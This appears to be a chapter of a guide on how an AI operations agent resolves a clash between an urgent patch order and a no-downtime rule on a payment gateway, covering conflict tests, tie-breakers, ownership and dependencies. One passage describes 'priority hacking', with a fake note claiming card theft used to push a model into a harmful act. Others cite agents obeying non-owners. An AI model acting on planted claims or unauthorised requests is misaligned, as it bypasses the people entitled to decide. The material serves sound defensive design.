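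Partial failures are harder to classify. If half of all payments fail for two minutes under steady traffic, counting by requests makes this equal to one minute of complete outage, well within a 99.99% monthly budget. AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022) makes a 99.99% commitment to customers who spread their machines across separate sites, but that commitment covers only outages in which all of those machines lose their connections at once, so losing half of them would not count. A second commitment covers each machine individually, but at 99.5% a month it allows about three and a half hours without a connection. IXOPAY would count the two minutes as downtime and reduce the compensation to match the share of operations affected. Some payments fail on any busy day even when nobody touches the gateway, so a literal reading of "no downtime", which might not allow even one failed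 payment, is unrealistic. The person who set the rule has to choose what level of failure counts as downtime.

Many rules also allow an exception for emergencies, but organisations disagree about whether an urgent patch qualifies. The University of St. Thomas' *IT Change Management Policy* (2022) names a critical security patch as an example of an emergency change and requires approval from IT leadership or the manager handling a major incident. The University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* allows emergency changes only in response to a service outage. A patch for a serious flaw that nobody has yet exploited would therefore qualify at St. Thomas but not at North Dakota. TabaPay's *2026 Holiday Freeze Schedule* (2026) limits the payment company to processing "critical changes" on the strictest days. If the retailer's rule has a similarly worded exception, the agent should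 ask whether the patch qualifies rather than grant itself the exception.

### When an interruption can injure people

A security specialist might object that uptime is only a convenience, since a shopper can pay ten minutes later but nobody can take back stolen card details. For a shop, that is often a good argument. *Embracing Risk* gives an example in which Google's engineers would also accept downtime. If a fault shows one user's private contacts to another, it is appropriate to take the whole service down while they fix it.

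The objection fails when people's safety depends on the system. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an extract from Google's book, calls 100% reliability the wrong target for "basically everything" but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. A hospital server that carries alarms from bedside monitors to the nurses' station is closer to those exceptions than to the payment gateway. If an agent restarts it, no alarm gets through for six minutes, and a patient's heart could stop in that time. In a chemical plant, restarting the controller for a reactor's cooling could let the reactor overheat. Staff can make these restarts safer by posting a nurse in each room or shutting the reactor down first, but an agent with access only to the software cannot do either.

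Leaving the flaw open can injure people too. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. So a hospital, like a shop, cannot automatically put uptime ahead of security. For the alarm server, the decision depends on how likely an attack is before the patch goes in and whether staff can watch the patients during the restart. Clinical staff have to answer the second question because the agent cannot work it out from the patch or the server's logs.

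## How to tell a real conflict from an apparent one

An order to patch a machine at once conflicts with a ban on downtime only if the agent can't follow both, which depends on what it can do and on facts it may not have. Patching one gateway node at a time might satisfy both orders, but not if the retailer's ban on downtime is actually a change freeze. Before it changes the gateway, the agent needs a way to tell whether some plan satisfies both orders, no plan does, or it knows too little to say.

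### The test

Let A be the set of actions available to the agent, where an action is a whole plan, such as patching one node, checking it and then patching the other. Doing nothing also counts as an action. Let W be the set of situations that are still possible after the agent's checks. For example, in one situation the switch between the nodes works and the security team insists on the patch, while in another the switch fails and the team would accept a firewall rule. If a rule is vague, each plausible reading of it belongs in a separate situation.

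For an action a in a situation w, the agent needs three yes-or-no answers:

- **S(a,w):** Does the action meet the security directive?
- **U(a,w):** Does it meet the uptime rule?
- **P(a,w):** Does the agent have authority to take it? This means permission from someone entitled to give it, not just an account that can run the command.

An action *works* in a situation if all three answers are yes. There are three possible results:

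- **Compatible plan:** at least one action in A works in every situation in W.
- **Genuine conflict:** no action in A works in any situation in W.
- **Undetermined case:** neither of the above is true.

Every case gets exactly one of the three results. An undetermined case is defined as any case the other two don't cover, and a compatible plan rules out a genuine conflict because an action that works in every situation works in at least one. This holds only if W contains at least one situation. If W is empty, the agent's facts contradict each other, and it has to find the wrong one before it can use the test.

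A compatible plan has to be a single action that meets both orders in every situation in W. Suppose W contains only two situations. In one, the security team accepts a firewall rule until Tuesday, but the switch fails. In the other, the team insists on the patch, and the switch works. The firewall rule meets both orders only in the first situation, and patching one node at a time meets both only in the second. The agent can therefore meet both orders in either situation, but it has to find out which one it is in before it acts.

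Accurate new information can only remove situations from W. An action that works in every situation still works in all those that remain, and if no action worked in any situation before, none works now. New facts therefore cannot overturn a compatible plan or a genuine conflict, but they can settle an undetermined case. Checking takes time, though, and A shrinks as the deadline approaches, so an undetermined case can become a genuine conflict if the agent investigates for too long. Five minutes before the deadline, for example, the agent can no longer restart two nodes in turn, because each restart takes six minutes.

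Taken literally, "every situation" is too strict, because any machine can break down without warning, including the one gateway node that is still taking payments while the other restarts. If the agent counted that possibility, patching one node at a time would never pass. Somebody with authority over the service has to decide which risks the agent may ignore, much as managers do when they approve an error budget. If nobody has decided, an agent that drops a situation from W because it seems unlikely is setting the company's risk tolerance on its own.

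### The test applied to the gateway

Suppose for now that the retailer's rule bans only interruptions, that the security team requires the patch itself by the team's deadline, and that the agent is allowed to take every action on its list. The only unknown is whether switching between the nodes will work under the weekend's traffic.

| Action | If the switch works | If the switch fails |
|---|---|---|
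| Patch one node at a time | Works | Interrupts payments |
| Patch and restart both nodes together | Interrupts payments | Interrupts payments |
| Block the route of attack now, patch on Tuesday | Misses the deadline | Misses the deadline |
| Do nothing until Tuesday | Misses the deadline | Misses the deadline |

The case is undetermined until the switch is tested, because one action meets all three requirements in the left-hand column and no action does in the other. If a test shows that the switch works, only the left-hand column applies and the agent has a compatible plan. If the switch fails and neither order has an exception, the agent faces a genuine conflict. An exception would change the answers in the table. For example, if the right manager approved a six-minute outage at four on Saturday morning, restarting both nodes together would meet all three requirements.

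In the full example, the agent also has to find out whether the rule bans all changes and whether the security team would accept a firewall rule until Tuesday. Along with whether the switch works, that makes three yes-or-no questions and eight possible situations. In the four where the rule bans all changes, no action works, since even adding a firewall rule is a change. In the other four, the firewall rule works if the team accepts it, and patching one node at a time works if the switch does. Of those four, only the one where the team insists on the patch and the switch fails has no working action.

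Laying out the situations also shows the agent which questions to ask first. If the rule's author confirms that it bans only interruptions, and the security team accepts the firewall rule, the agent can follow both instructions without anyone testing the switch, provided the firewall lets genuine payments through. If the author replies that the rule is a freeze with no exceptions, the conflict is real, and a successful test of the switch would not resolve it. Sending two short messages may therefore be more useful than testing the switch during a sale, which is risky.

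### Collecting the rules, actions and facts

The agent has to look for rules beyond its own instructions. A limit on restarting the gateway could be in the change calendar, a customer contract, an internal target or a note in the inventory. For each rule, the agent should record who issued it, what it requires or forbids, which systems it covers, when it starts and ends, what exceptions it allows and who can grant them. It should also keep the original wording, because "no downtime on payment services" has at least two readings and a summary might preserve only one.

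Moffett and Sloman (1994), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, proposed a similar record for people and programs that manage large networks. For each policy they record:

- whether it permits, forbids, requires or discourages something
- whom it addresses
- which objects it covers
- what it is meant to achieve
- what limits it has, such as hours of the day

An agent needs the issuer as well, so that it knows whom to ask about an unclear rule.

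It can be hard to tell which machines a rule covers. Moffett and Sloman warn that if two applications represent the same computer as separate objects, the system cannot detect a conflict between them. The security team's scanner might list the gateway by its network address, while the business calendar lists only "payment services". An agent that fails to connect the two will conclude that the orders apply to different systems.

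Next, the agent lists its possible actions and works out what each would do. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes one method, designed for AI assistants in cars. A program turns written rules into conditions that software can check. To estimate the state the car would be in, the program takes the latest reading from each tool, applies every action the assistant has taken since, and then applies the actions the assistant proposes. It compares this estimate with the rules and lists any further actions they require.

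A similar program for the gateway could start from a reading that both nodes are in service, simulate removing one, and predict that the other will keep taking payments. But that prediction assumes that the switch works, which the agent does not know. The method is good at catching a forgotten rule or a missing step, but it can't replace testing how the system behaves.

Finally, the agent marks each fact as verified, stale or missing. A fact is verified if the agent has checked it against the live system or someone in a position to know has confirmed it. It is stale if the evidence for it was once good but may no longer hold.

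| What the agent needs to know | What it has | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| How many nodes the gateway has | Today's read-only query | Verified |
| Whether the switch works | A test from 14 months ago | Stale |
| Whether one node can carry the weekend's traffic | No recent load test | Missing |
| Whether the rule bans all changes | An ambiguous phrase | Missing |
| Who can accept the risk | The name of a dissolved team | Missing |
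| What the two unlisted callers do | Traffic records that show only that they exist | Missing |

If a stale or missing fact could change one of the three answers for an action, W has to include each possibility. How soon a fact goes stale depends on how quickly it changes. The number of nodes may stay the same for years, but Thursday's traffic figure is already unreliable on the first day of the sale.

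### Earlier research on conflicting policies

Computer scientists began sorting policy conflicts into types long before language models, because they wanted programs to handle routine network management. Moffett and Sloman separated policies that cause somebody to act from policies that give somebody the authority to act, and an action needs both. In one of their examples, the manager of a public network may read the status of its machines but has no duty to report it, while a college's manager has a duty to report the status but no authority to read it. Either the public network's manager can take on the reporting or the college's manager can get access. Likewise, if an agent has orders to patch a machine but no authority to restart it, the machine's owner can either restart it or authorise the agent to do so.

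Moffett and Sloman also argue that two policies can conflict only if they overlap, meaning that they share a person or object. Lupu and Sloman (1997) point out in *Conflict analysis for management policies* that overlaps are unavoidable in a large organisation and often harmless. An overlap is therefore only a reason to look more closely, and an agent that raised an alarm whenever two rules mentioned the gateway would mostly waste people's time.

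The simplest conflicts are visible in the wording. Damianou, Bandara and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches*, list three types from a classification that Lupu and Sloman published in 1999:

- In an **authorisation conflict**, one policy permits an action and another forbids it.
- In an **obligation conflict**, one policy requires an action and another forbids it.
- In an **unauthorised obligation**, a policy requires somebody to take an action for which they have no authority.

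A program can find all three by comparing policies, without information about what the actions do. This comparison would miss the problem at the gateway, because one order is about patching and the other is about downtime, and they conflict only because this patch needs a restart. Moffett and Sloman call this a conflict of goals, and their example closely resembles the gateway case. A "Maintain" operation takes a computer out of service, while a "Schedule" operation needs it in service, so nobody can do both at once. To detect the conflict, a program needs information about what the two operations do to the computer.

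Work on language models often starts with more clear-cut contradictions. When generating test cases, *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conflict as a new instruction "impossible to satisfy simultaneously with the original", such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". It leaves out constraints too vague to have a clear opposite. That makes sense for test cases that need definite answers, but "no downtime" is vague in this way. The three-way test can handle such a rule by putting each reading in a separate situation.

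Damianou and colleagues also distinguish static conflicts, which exist whatever state the system is in, from dynamic ones, which arise only in particular states. Finding dynamic conflicts in advance requires analysing every possible state of the system, which is rarely practical for a whole company's network. An agent patching one gateway has an easier job, because it need only consider the unknowns that affect its own actions, and it can eliminate many of them with read-only checks.

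Two of Moffett and Sloman's judgements need care when the manager is an AI agent. First, they consider it less serious when one policy requires an action that another forbids, because a reference monitor, software that checks every action against the permissions in force, will block it. The monitor can do this only if somebody has recorded the ban in those permissions. The retailer's ban is in a business calendar, so if the agent's account has restart rights, nothing will stop the command. Second, they see no conflict when somebody has a power but has been told not to use it yet, which they regard as commonplace. An agent may be in this position all weekend, with rights that make the restart possible and an uptime rule that still forbids it.

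### How access-control software combines rules

Access-control software must return a decision even when its rules conflict. XACML is a standard language for writing such rules, and the standards body OASIS published version 3.0 in 2013. When someone requests an action, a decision program evaluates the applicable rules and merges their results with a combining algorithm. The outcome is Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (the program could not evaluate the rules properly).

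OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps this approach. A single Deny decides the outcome under its deny-overrides algorithm, as does a single Permit under permit-overrides. The first-applicable algorithm uses the result of the first rule in the list that applies. Organisations can also write their own algorithms.

Suppose the agent asks such a program whether it may restart one gateway node on Friday afternoon. The security team's rule permits the restart and the business calendar's rule denies it. The program refuses the restart under deny-overrides and allows it under permit-overrides, while under first-applicable the answer depends on which rule is listed first. All three methods give a quick and repeatable answer, but only about that one restart. A refusal leaves the directive unmet, and the program does not look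 for another action, such as a firewall rule, that would satisfy both sides.

Indeterminate describes a failure to evaluate the rules for one request, which is different from the undetermined case. An agent might be able to evaluate every rule in every situation and still have an undetermined case because it doesn't know which situation it is in.

### Testing the tie-breakers

An agent that applies a tie-breaker before looking for a plan that satisfies both rules may break a rule it could have kept. A tie-breaker is a general principle for choosing which of two rules to obey. Tie-breakers have good uses, but applying one means disobeying the other rule. The lecture slide *Priorities are available and useful* gives the usual grounds for the choice: recency, specificity, authority and reliability. Access-control systems often also give priority to prohibitions.

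**Higher rank wins.** Ranking the rules works when one organisation has fixed the ranks in advance. Moffett and Sloman describe a US Department of Defense scheme in which mandatory security rules override discretionary permissions, which override a default of no access. The retailer has no such scheme. If the agent ranks the security team above the sales department, it will restart the gateway at the busiest hour even if the switch fails. It would do the same for a minor flaw, because rank does not depend on how much harm is at stake. If the agent ranks the sales department higher, repeated sales events could keep the flaw open indefinitely. Giving every rule a priority number does not help either. Damianou and colleagues warn that this easily produces inconsistent behaviour when several people assign the numbers. Here, both departments could mark their own rule as critical.

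Even clear ranks may not be enough for an agent built on a language model. No model tested in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) followed the declared order of even two ranks of instructions in 95% of its usable replies. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* They represent a model's priorities as a graph, with an arrow from each instruction or value to those it outweighs, and argue that the arrows can change with the context. An attacker could exploit this by inventing a context in which a harmful request serves a value that the model ranks above safety. They call this priority hacking. In the gateway's case, somebody could add a note to the patching order claiming that thieves are already copying card numbers. Tang and colleagues propose that the model check such claims against trustworthy outside sources before it acts,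 which would expose some false alarms. But if the claim were true, the agent would still not know whether it may stop payments. Tang and colleagues accept that some conflicts between values have no agreed answer even when the facts are clear.

**The more specific rule wins.** People normally treat a rule about one server as an exception to a rule about all servers. The directive is more specific about the machine, since it concerns one flaw in one gateway, while the uptime rule covers all payment services. But the uptime rule is more specific about time, since it was written for this weekend. The principle doesn't establish whether the machine or the weekend matters more, so the agent would have to decide.

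If one person gives an instruction and later changes it, the agent should usually follow the later version. This is less reliable when the rules come from two departments, because one may have issued the later rule only because it didn't know about the earlier one. At the gateway, the security team ordered the patch on Friday morning, and the sales department probably planned its rule weeks earlier, so an agent following the later rule would install the patch. But if a calendar program resent the sales rule at ten o'clock as a reminder, an agent that compared message dates would follow that rule instead, although nobody had made a new decision.

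**Prohibition wins.** Damianou and colleagues describe this as a "do no harm" approach, which assumes that preventing an action is more benign than allowing it. That is usually right for access to a confidential file, but leaving an exposed payment gateway as it is keeps the flaw open to attackers for the whole weekend. The result also depends on how the rules are phrased. The prohibition "Do not interrupt payments" could be written as an obligation, "Keep payments running", and the directive to patch could be written as a prohibition, "Do not leave this flaw unpatched after Monday". An agent that followed the principle could therefore reach opposite results from two versions of the same pair of orders. An agent that applied it strictly would also ignore a properly approved exception, because an exception is a permission and the ban would override it.

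Reliability is more useful, but only for choosing between factual claims. For example, this week's traffic records are better evidence of which systems call the gateway than an old dependency register. Relying on the traffic records may remove some situations from W, but it does not help the agent choose between two authentic orders from people who both meant what they wrote.

Combining the tie-breakers does not solve the problem, because they can give different results. Going with the majority can even produce a cycle. Suppose rank puts three instructions in the order X, Y, Z; specificity puts them in the order Y, Z, X; and recency puts them in the order Z, X, Y. Two of the three tie-breakers then put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X.

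A tie-breaker is legitimate if someone with the necessary authority has adopted it for the case at hand. If the retailer's written policy lets an exploited flaw override a sales freeze, the agent should record that as an exception to the uptime rule and include the exception when it runs the test. Lupu and Sloman's tool used precedence in a similarly limited way, to ignore potential conflicts that an existing order of priority already settled, so that a person had fewer left to resolve. Another option in Damianou and colleagues' survey is to declare an error whenever two policies conflict, which they find uninteresting because the system cannot recover by itself. For a payment gateway during a sale, an error that reaches the right person may be the best result.

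### Where the test can go wrong

The agent can apply the test correctly and still get a wrong result if its inputs are wrong. A missing rule can make a forbidden action look acceptable. For instance, the retailer's contract with its bank might require a week's notice before any change to the gateway. If the agent has not seen the contract, it may choose a plan that breaches it. Adding a requirement can rule out a plan but never make one acceptable, so the agent can only show that a plan is compatible with the rules it has found. An exception can make a forbidden plan acceptable, so an agent that overlooks one may report a genuine conflict where none exists.

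Leaving an action off the list also produces false conflicts. For example, staff might be able to add a temporary third node to the gateway, so that two nodes keep taking payments while each original node restarts. An agent that considered only the existing two nodes would miss this option and could report a conflict that doesn't exist. A finding that no action works covers only the actions on the list, so whoever decides what to do next should see that list.

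Wrong records can cause either error, because they may lead the agent to remove the real situation from W. An agent that read only one of the two end dates in GitLab's freeze notice would have had no reason to doubt that date. Comparing two sources helps if they are independent, but a dependency register compiled from the inventory will repeat the inventory's mistakes.

Even accurate inputs can go out of date while the agent works. CISA may add the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, or traffic may double after the load test. The agent should repeat the relevant checks just before the first restart and again before the second. If the first node comes back slower than before, it may be unable to carry all the payments while the second restarts, in which case the plan no longer satisfies both instructions.

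## When it is unclear who owns the system

The retailer's inventory lists a dissolved team as the owner of the payment gateway. If the agent needs an exception to the uptime rule, or more time to patch, it has to find someone with the authority to grant it. Even an up-to-date inventory might not be enough, because people use "owner" for at least four roles, often held by different people.

### Four meanings of "owner"

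- **Paying for the system.** The budget holder can approve spending, for example on a third gateway node.
- **Operating it.** The operations staff answer its alarms and know whether anyone is free to supervise a restart tonight.
- **Understanding it.** An engineer who built the gateway may know whether the switch between its nodes still works.
- **Accepting risk for it.** The asset owner can decide, on the organisation's behalf, that a possible harm is worth bearing.

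Only the asset owner can authorise the agent to break a rule, and some rules also need someone else's agreement. A customer has to waive its own contract, and an exception to a change freeze may need a named manager's approval. People in the other three roles can still help the agent avoid needing an exception. For example, if the engineer can show that the switch works, the agent may be able to patch the gateway without an outage.

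US federal agencies formally separate the roles. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) has separate entries for the business owner, the system owner, the system administrator and the authorizing official. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines the last as the person who formally assumes responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. A representative can do almost all of this official's work, but according to the crosswalk, "risk acceptance cannot be delegated". Private companies can be less strict. GitLab lets a vice-president's delegate approve exceptions to its freeze. An agent therefore has to look up whether a deputy may decide.

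The security team that orders a patch usually doesn't own the asset. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the business should own the risk of not updating. The retailer's security team can relax its own deadline by agreeing to wait until Tuesday, but somebody on the business side should still accept the risk of an attack over the weekend.

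### Where organisations record ownership

| Record | Whom it usually names | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management database (CMDB), a register of systems and their settings | A team or manager whom somebody entered by hand | The entry stays the same after a reorganisation |
| Cloud tag, a label on a rented machine or service | The person or team that set it up | People leave it blank, or copy it along with a template |
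| Code repository | Reviewers of the code, and authors of past changes | Neither group necessarily runs the system |
| On-call rota | Whoever answers alarms this week | That person may have no power to approve an outage |
| Audit log | The account that made a change | The account may belong to an automated program |

Some of these records may not exist. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) examines one organisation that did not use the standard owner and team tags on any of its cloud resources. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a project can list the people responsible for each file in a CODEOWNERS file. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found that only 6.75% of the most popular projects do so. The median project with such a file names a single individual, who may be away when an agent needs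 an answer.

Systems in large companies also change owners often. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes about 100,000 scheduled data-processing jobs at Facebook whose owners changed about 10,000 times in four months, partly because Facebook was correcting its records at the time. The paper also notes that an asset can have one owner for reviewing code and another for responding to incidents, so a single "owner" field may be accurate for only one of these purposes.

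### How accurate the records are

The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined a full export of more than 25,000 equipment records at the US National Archives and found that the "assigned to" field was empty in 78% of them. Some of the others still named former employees. The problems date from a change of contractor in 2022, when the outgoing firm did not hand over complete data. The field normally names the person who uses a device, so even if it were filled in, an agent could not necessarily learn from it who is authorized to accept risk for a server.

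The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026) covers whole systems, which are more like the payment gateway. Auditors checked the records of 21 working systems and found only one that met all the department's requirements. The sample was not random, and the auditors considered many of the defects minor, so the other 20 records were not necessarily useless. A more serious problem is that the department's quarterly checks leave out more than 60% of its systems. In 2023, after a ransomware attack on a system outside its security oversight, the department ordered a complete check, which found unrecorded systems in ten of its more than 40 agencies and offices.

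Canada's government has struggled to build a complete inventory of its devices. The work began in 2017 and will continue until at least 2027, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Gaps exist in the federal government's approach to defending against cyber security* (2025).

An audit of the US tax agency had a better result. MeriTalk (2026) reports that about 22,000 employees left the agency between April and July 2025, with more than 32,000 pieces of equipment in their names. By November the agency listed only 4% of the equipment as unreturned, and it later found more than half of those items. But employees have to return their laptops when they leave, which prompts someone to update the record. A server stays in place when its owner leaves, and it may run for years before anyone needs to know who is responsible for it.

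These audits count missing records, empty fields and lost devices, mainly in government. None measures how often the named owner of a production system is the person authorized to accept risk for it, which is what a patching agent most needs to know.

Gilat and colleagues tested whether AI can work out ownership from other evidence. They had two systems look for the people connected to the same 100 cloud resources. One had studied the organisation's habits beforehand and searched its tickets, code history, logs and staff directories. The other was a general-purpose coding agent with read-only access and no preparation. The prepared system found at least one person with a verified connection for 99 of the resources, and the unprepared agent did so for 89. Both found almost everyone identified as an owner or creator by a resource's name or records. They differed most on people who had worked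 directly on a resource but were not identified in this way. There were 123 such people, and the prepared system found 117 of them while the unprepared agent found 47.

Gilat and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, tested one organisation of about 75 people. A language model judged the evidence, and the totals include only people whom at least one of the two systems found. The researchers also counted anyone who builds, changes or runs a resource as an owner. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent can find somebody worth asking, but they don't show that it can find the person who has the authority to approve an outage.

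### How to confirm who has authority

An agent can combine these records with a direct question to the supposed owner:

1. **Define the decision.** Allowing a six-minute outage on Saturday and leaving the flaw open until Tuesday are different decisions, and they may need different people.
2. **Compare independent records.** If the CMDB copies its owner field from a cloud tag, the two will agree even when both are wrong.
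3. **Check the dates.** An entry older than the last reorganisation is stale, and the agent should check that the person is still in the staff directory.
4. **Ask the supposed owner.** The agent should ask whether this person is accountable for the system now, and which policy or appointment allows them to accept this particular risk.
5. **Treat disagreement or silence as unresolved.** The agent then has to ask somebody more senior, because a missing reply is not an approval.
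6. **Check again just before acting.** The owner may have changed, or withdrawn the approval, since the agent asked.

Checking suggested owners against the staff directory is simple and catches many errors. In the study by Gilat and colleagues, 12 of the prepared system's suggestions and 10 of the other agent's failed the evaluation. Eight in each group were people who had left or did not appear in the directories. The search is also cheap, at about 63 US cents per resource for the prepared system, not counting its initial study of the organisation.

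*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a way to automate the last step. In its experiments, somebody withdraws an approval after the agent has read it. One safeguard publishes the agent's change only if, at that moment, the approval is still the version the agent read. The payment gateway would need a similar check before each restart.

Until the agent confirms an approval, the authority term P(a,w) may be yes in some situations and no in others, so a plan that depends on the approval is not yet compatible.

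### Why an edit or a relayed message is not enough

The last person to edit a system is often easy to find, but may have only corrected a spelling mistake in a settings file. Sometimes an automated program made the edit. Gilat and colleagues trace such a program's work back to the ticket or code change behind it, and treat the people involved as possible owners. They give anyone who builds or changes a resource the same top rank as its named owner. That ranking is sensible for deciding whom to tell about a flaw, but an agent should not use it to decide who may approve an outage. Lulla and colleagues found that the declared owners of code are often not the people who change it most.

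To rely on a chat message such as "the director is fine with it", the agent has to assume that the sender is genuine, that the director agreed, that the agreement covers this restart and that the director has the power to give it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) quotes a legal definition of agency in which a principal agrees that somebody else will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A relayed message is only evidence that the principal agreed, but it does give the agent someone to look up and contact directly.

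Current agents can be careless about ownership. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes agents that accepted superficial signs of identity as proof of an owner's authority. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. According to the review, a task can also appear to succeed even though its approval was invalid, which makes it hard to work out afterwards who was responsible.

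### Three hard cases

If the team that owned a machine no longer exists, the agent should start with the reorganisation announcement, which may say where the team's work went. If it doesn't, the manager the team reported to is a sensible person to ask first. That manager still has to confirm ownership, because the budget may have gone to one department and the duties to another. Former members of the team can explain how the machine works, but they no longer have authority over it. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that the most suitable owners may have just left the company, and that staff may reject a suggested owner or refer the question to somebody else. People therefore have to agree on who takes responsibility, even when software can propose a name from the logs.

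Suppose a retail unit and a wholesale unit use the same database platform. The wholesale director wants the patch tonight, and the retail director refuses any restart. Each can accept risk only for their own unit, but a restart would cause an outage for retail, and waiting would leave wholesale's data exposed. The agent can ask the platform's engineers whether they could patch wholesale's part separately. If they can't, the decision belongs to a manager with authority over both units, even if one director replies sooner or runs a much larger unit. Federal agencies try to settle this in advance. In NIST's crosswalk, the authorizing official sets a system's boundary, and so determines which parts one person answers for.

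When a supplier runs the system, the supplier's engineers understand it, but the customer suffers much of the harm if it fails. The engineers can tell the agent whether the patch is in place and when they could restart, and the contract should establish whether they may interrupt the service. They cannot accept the customer's risk unless the customer has given them that power. The US government does not let suppliers accept risk for its own systems. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of a NIST security rule, requires authorizing officials to be federal employees.

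A supplier's delay does not relieve the customer of responsibility either. The UK Department for Education's *Vulnerability management policy* covers container images, which are ready-to-run software packages. The department's teams cannot use problems at an image's source as a reason to leave flaws in it, and have to build a new image or add the missing patches themselves.

### Finding the gateway's owner

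The gateway's inventory entry fails the date check, because the retailer dissolved the team in March. Suppose the agent looks further and finds four things:

- The on-call rota sends the gateway's alarms to the platform team.
- The finance system charges its costs to the head of online sales.
- An automated account made the last change, and the ticket behind it leads to an engineer from the dissolved team.
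- The platform team's on-call engineer writes in a chat that the payments director is happy with a short outage tonight.

The rota, the finance system and the ticket identify the people who operate, pay for and understand the gateway, but not who may accept risk for it. The chat message suggests the payments director, so the agent contacts her through the staff directory and asks about her authority. She confirms that she took over the gateway in March, but says that only the chief operating officer can grant an exception to the sales-weekend rule. The message was accurate, and the director did agree to an outage, but if the agent had restarted both nodes because of the message, it would still have broken the rule without authority.

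The agent may also need permission to miss the deadline. The security team would have to extend it, and under the NCSC's guidance the business would have to accept the risk of leaving the flaw open. The payments director may be able to accept that risk, since she is accountable for the gateway, but the agent should check the retailer's policy first. Meanwhile, it can ask the engineer from the dissolved team about the switch and the two unlisted callers, because the engineer doesn't need authority over the gateway to answer.

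### The danger of leaving an unowned machine unpatched

A security specialist might object that this procedure protects the wrong machines. A machine with no owner is probably not being monitored, so an attacker could stay on it unnoticed while the agent looks for a manager.

The breach at Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, supports this worry. In March 2017 the company sent an alert about a critical flaw to more than 400 employees, and its policy required a patch within 48 hours. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* reports that the developer who knew the company used the vulnerable software was not on the mailing list. The developer's manager received the alert but did not forward it. Attackers got in on 13 May, and the breach exposed the personal data of more than 145 million people.

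The blog post *The Equifax breach report* (Surfing Complexity, 2018) reproduces testimony from a separate congressional investigation. When investigators asked a former senior executive who owned the breached system, he could only guess, because "those people weren't designated". Naming an owner might not have prevented the breach, since the company's scans also failed to find the vulnerable software. But Equifax had more than nine weeks between the alert and the break-in, ample time to find somebody to take charge.

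The danger is therefore a strong reason to find a decision-maker quickly, but a poor reason to restart the machine without one, because the agent is likely to know least about the purpose and users of an unowned machine. Waiting is also risky. Souppaya and Scarfone write that an organisation by default accepts the risk posed by the software it uses. If nobody decides, the organisation runs the risk of an attack without anyone having judged it acceptable.

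An organisation can avoid much of the delay by naming a default owner for every system without a confirmed one. Similarly, Facebook staff normally escalated unowned assets until somebody took them. The default owner should be a named person with a deputy. The agent should be able to reach them at weekends, and company policy should let either of them accept risk. The policy can also authorise some actions in advance, such as blocking the route of attack on an unowned machine while the default owner decides about the patch. UK Government Security's *Implementing a vulnerability management process* recommends discussing plans for handling vulnerabilities with the senior responsible officer and the service owner, so they can agree that the proposed actions are proportionate.

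Default ownership should be temporary. At the US National Archives, the IT department kept equipment under its own name after issuing it to other offices because staff found that simpler, but those offices then could not oversee the equipment properly. A default owner who keeps hundreds of systems indefinitely would have the same problem, so the policy should set a deadline for giving each one a permanent owner. If the retailer had had such a policy, the agent could have called the gateway's default owner at 09:00 on Friday instead of starting with a team that no longer existed.

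## When other systems may depend on the one being patched

The agent needs to know who owns the gateway and which other systems depend on it. One system depends on another if it stops working properly when the other changes or stops. The retailer's uptime rule covers only payment services, so an agent could keep payments running, patch both nodes by the deadline and still stop the warehouse.

### Direct, indirect and hidden dependencies

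A dependency is direct if one system uses the other itself, as the shop's checkout does when it sends a card payment to the gateway. It is indirect if it runs through other systems. The order confirmation page needs the checkout, which needs the gateway, so the page depends on the gateway without contacting it.

A hidden dependency, whether direct or indirect, is one that does not appear in the records available to whoever makes the change. Many arise because two systems share a resource. For example, two programs may never contact each other but use the same database or login server, so if a patch to one program overloads the database, the other slows down too.

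The risk to dependent systems varies with what the patch does. A six-minute restart harms only the systems that need the gateway during those six minutes, and some of them will try again later. If the patch changes how the gateway answers requests, it can break any system that expects the old answers, including one that won't run for another month.

### How to find dependencies

Engineers have four common sources of evidence, and an agent can usually consult all of them without changing anything.

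| Source | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declared configuration | The connections that people wrote into settings files or a register | Addresses written directly into a program's code, and changes that nobody recorded |
| Traffic records | Which machines connected to which, and when | Systems that made no connection while the records were running |
| Request tracing | The path of a single request through several systems | Programs that do not pass on the request's label, and requests that the tool did not sample |
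| Package lists | The software components inside a program | Other systems that the program contacts while it runs |

Declared configuration can also list connections that no longer exist. A settings file may still include a reporting tool that the company switched off last year, so an agent that trusted the file would delay a patch to protect a tool that is no longer running.

Traffic records are better evidence of what happens now, but they cover a limited period. Suppose the retailer keeps them for 30 days and a tax report contacts the gateway once a quarter, or about every 91 days. A given 30-day record has a 30/91 chance of including the report, so the agent would miss it about two times out of three. The records also identify only machines, each of which may run several programs, and they seldom show why a connection took place.

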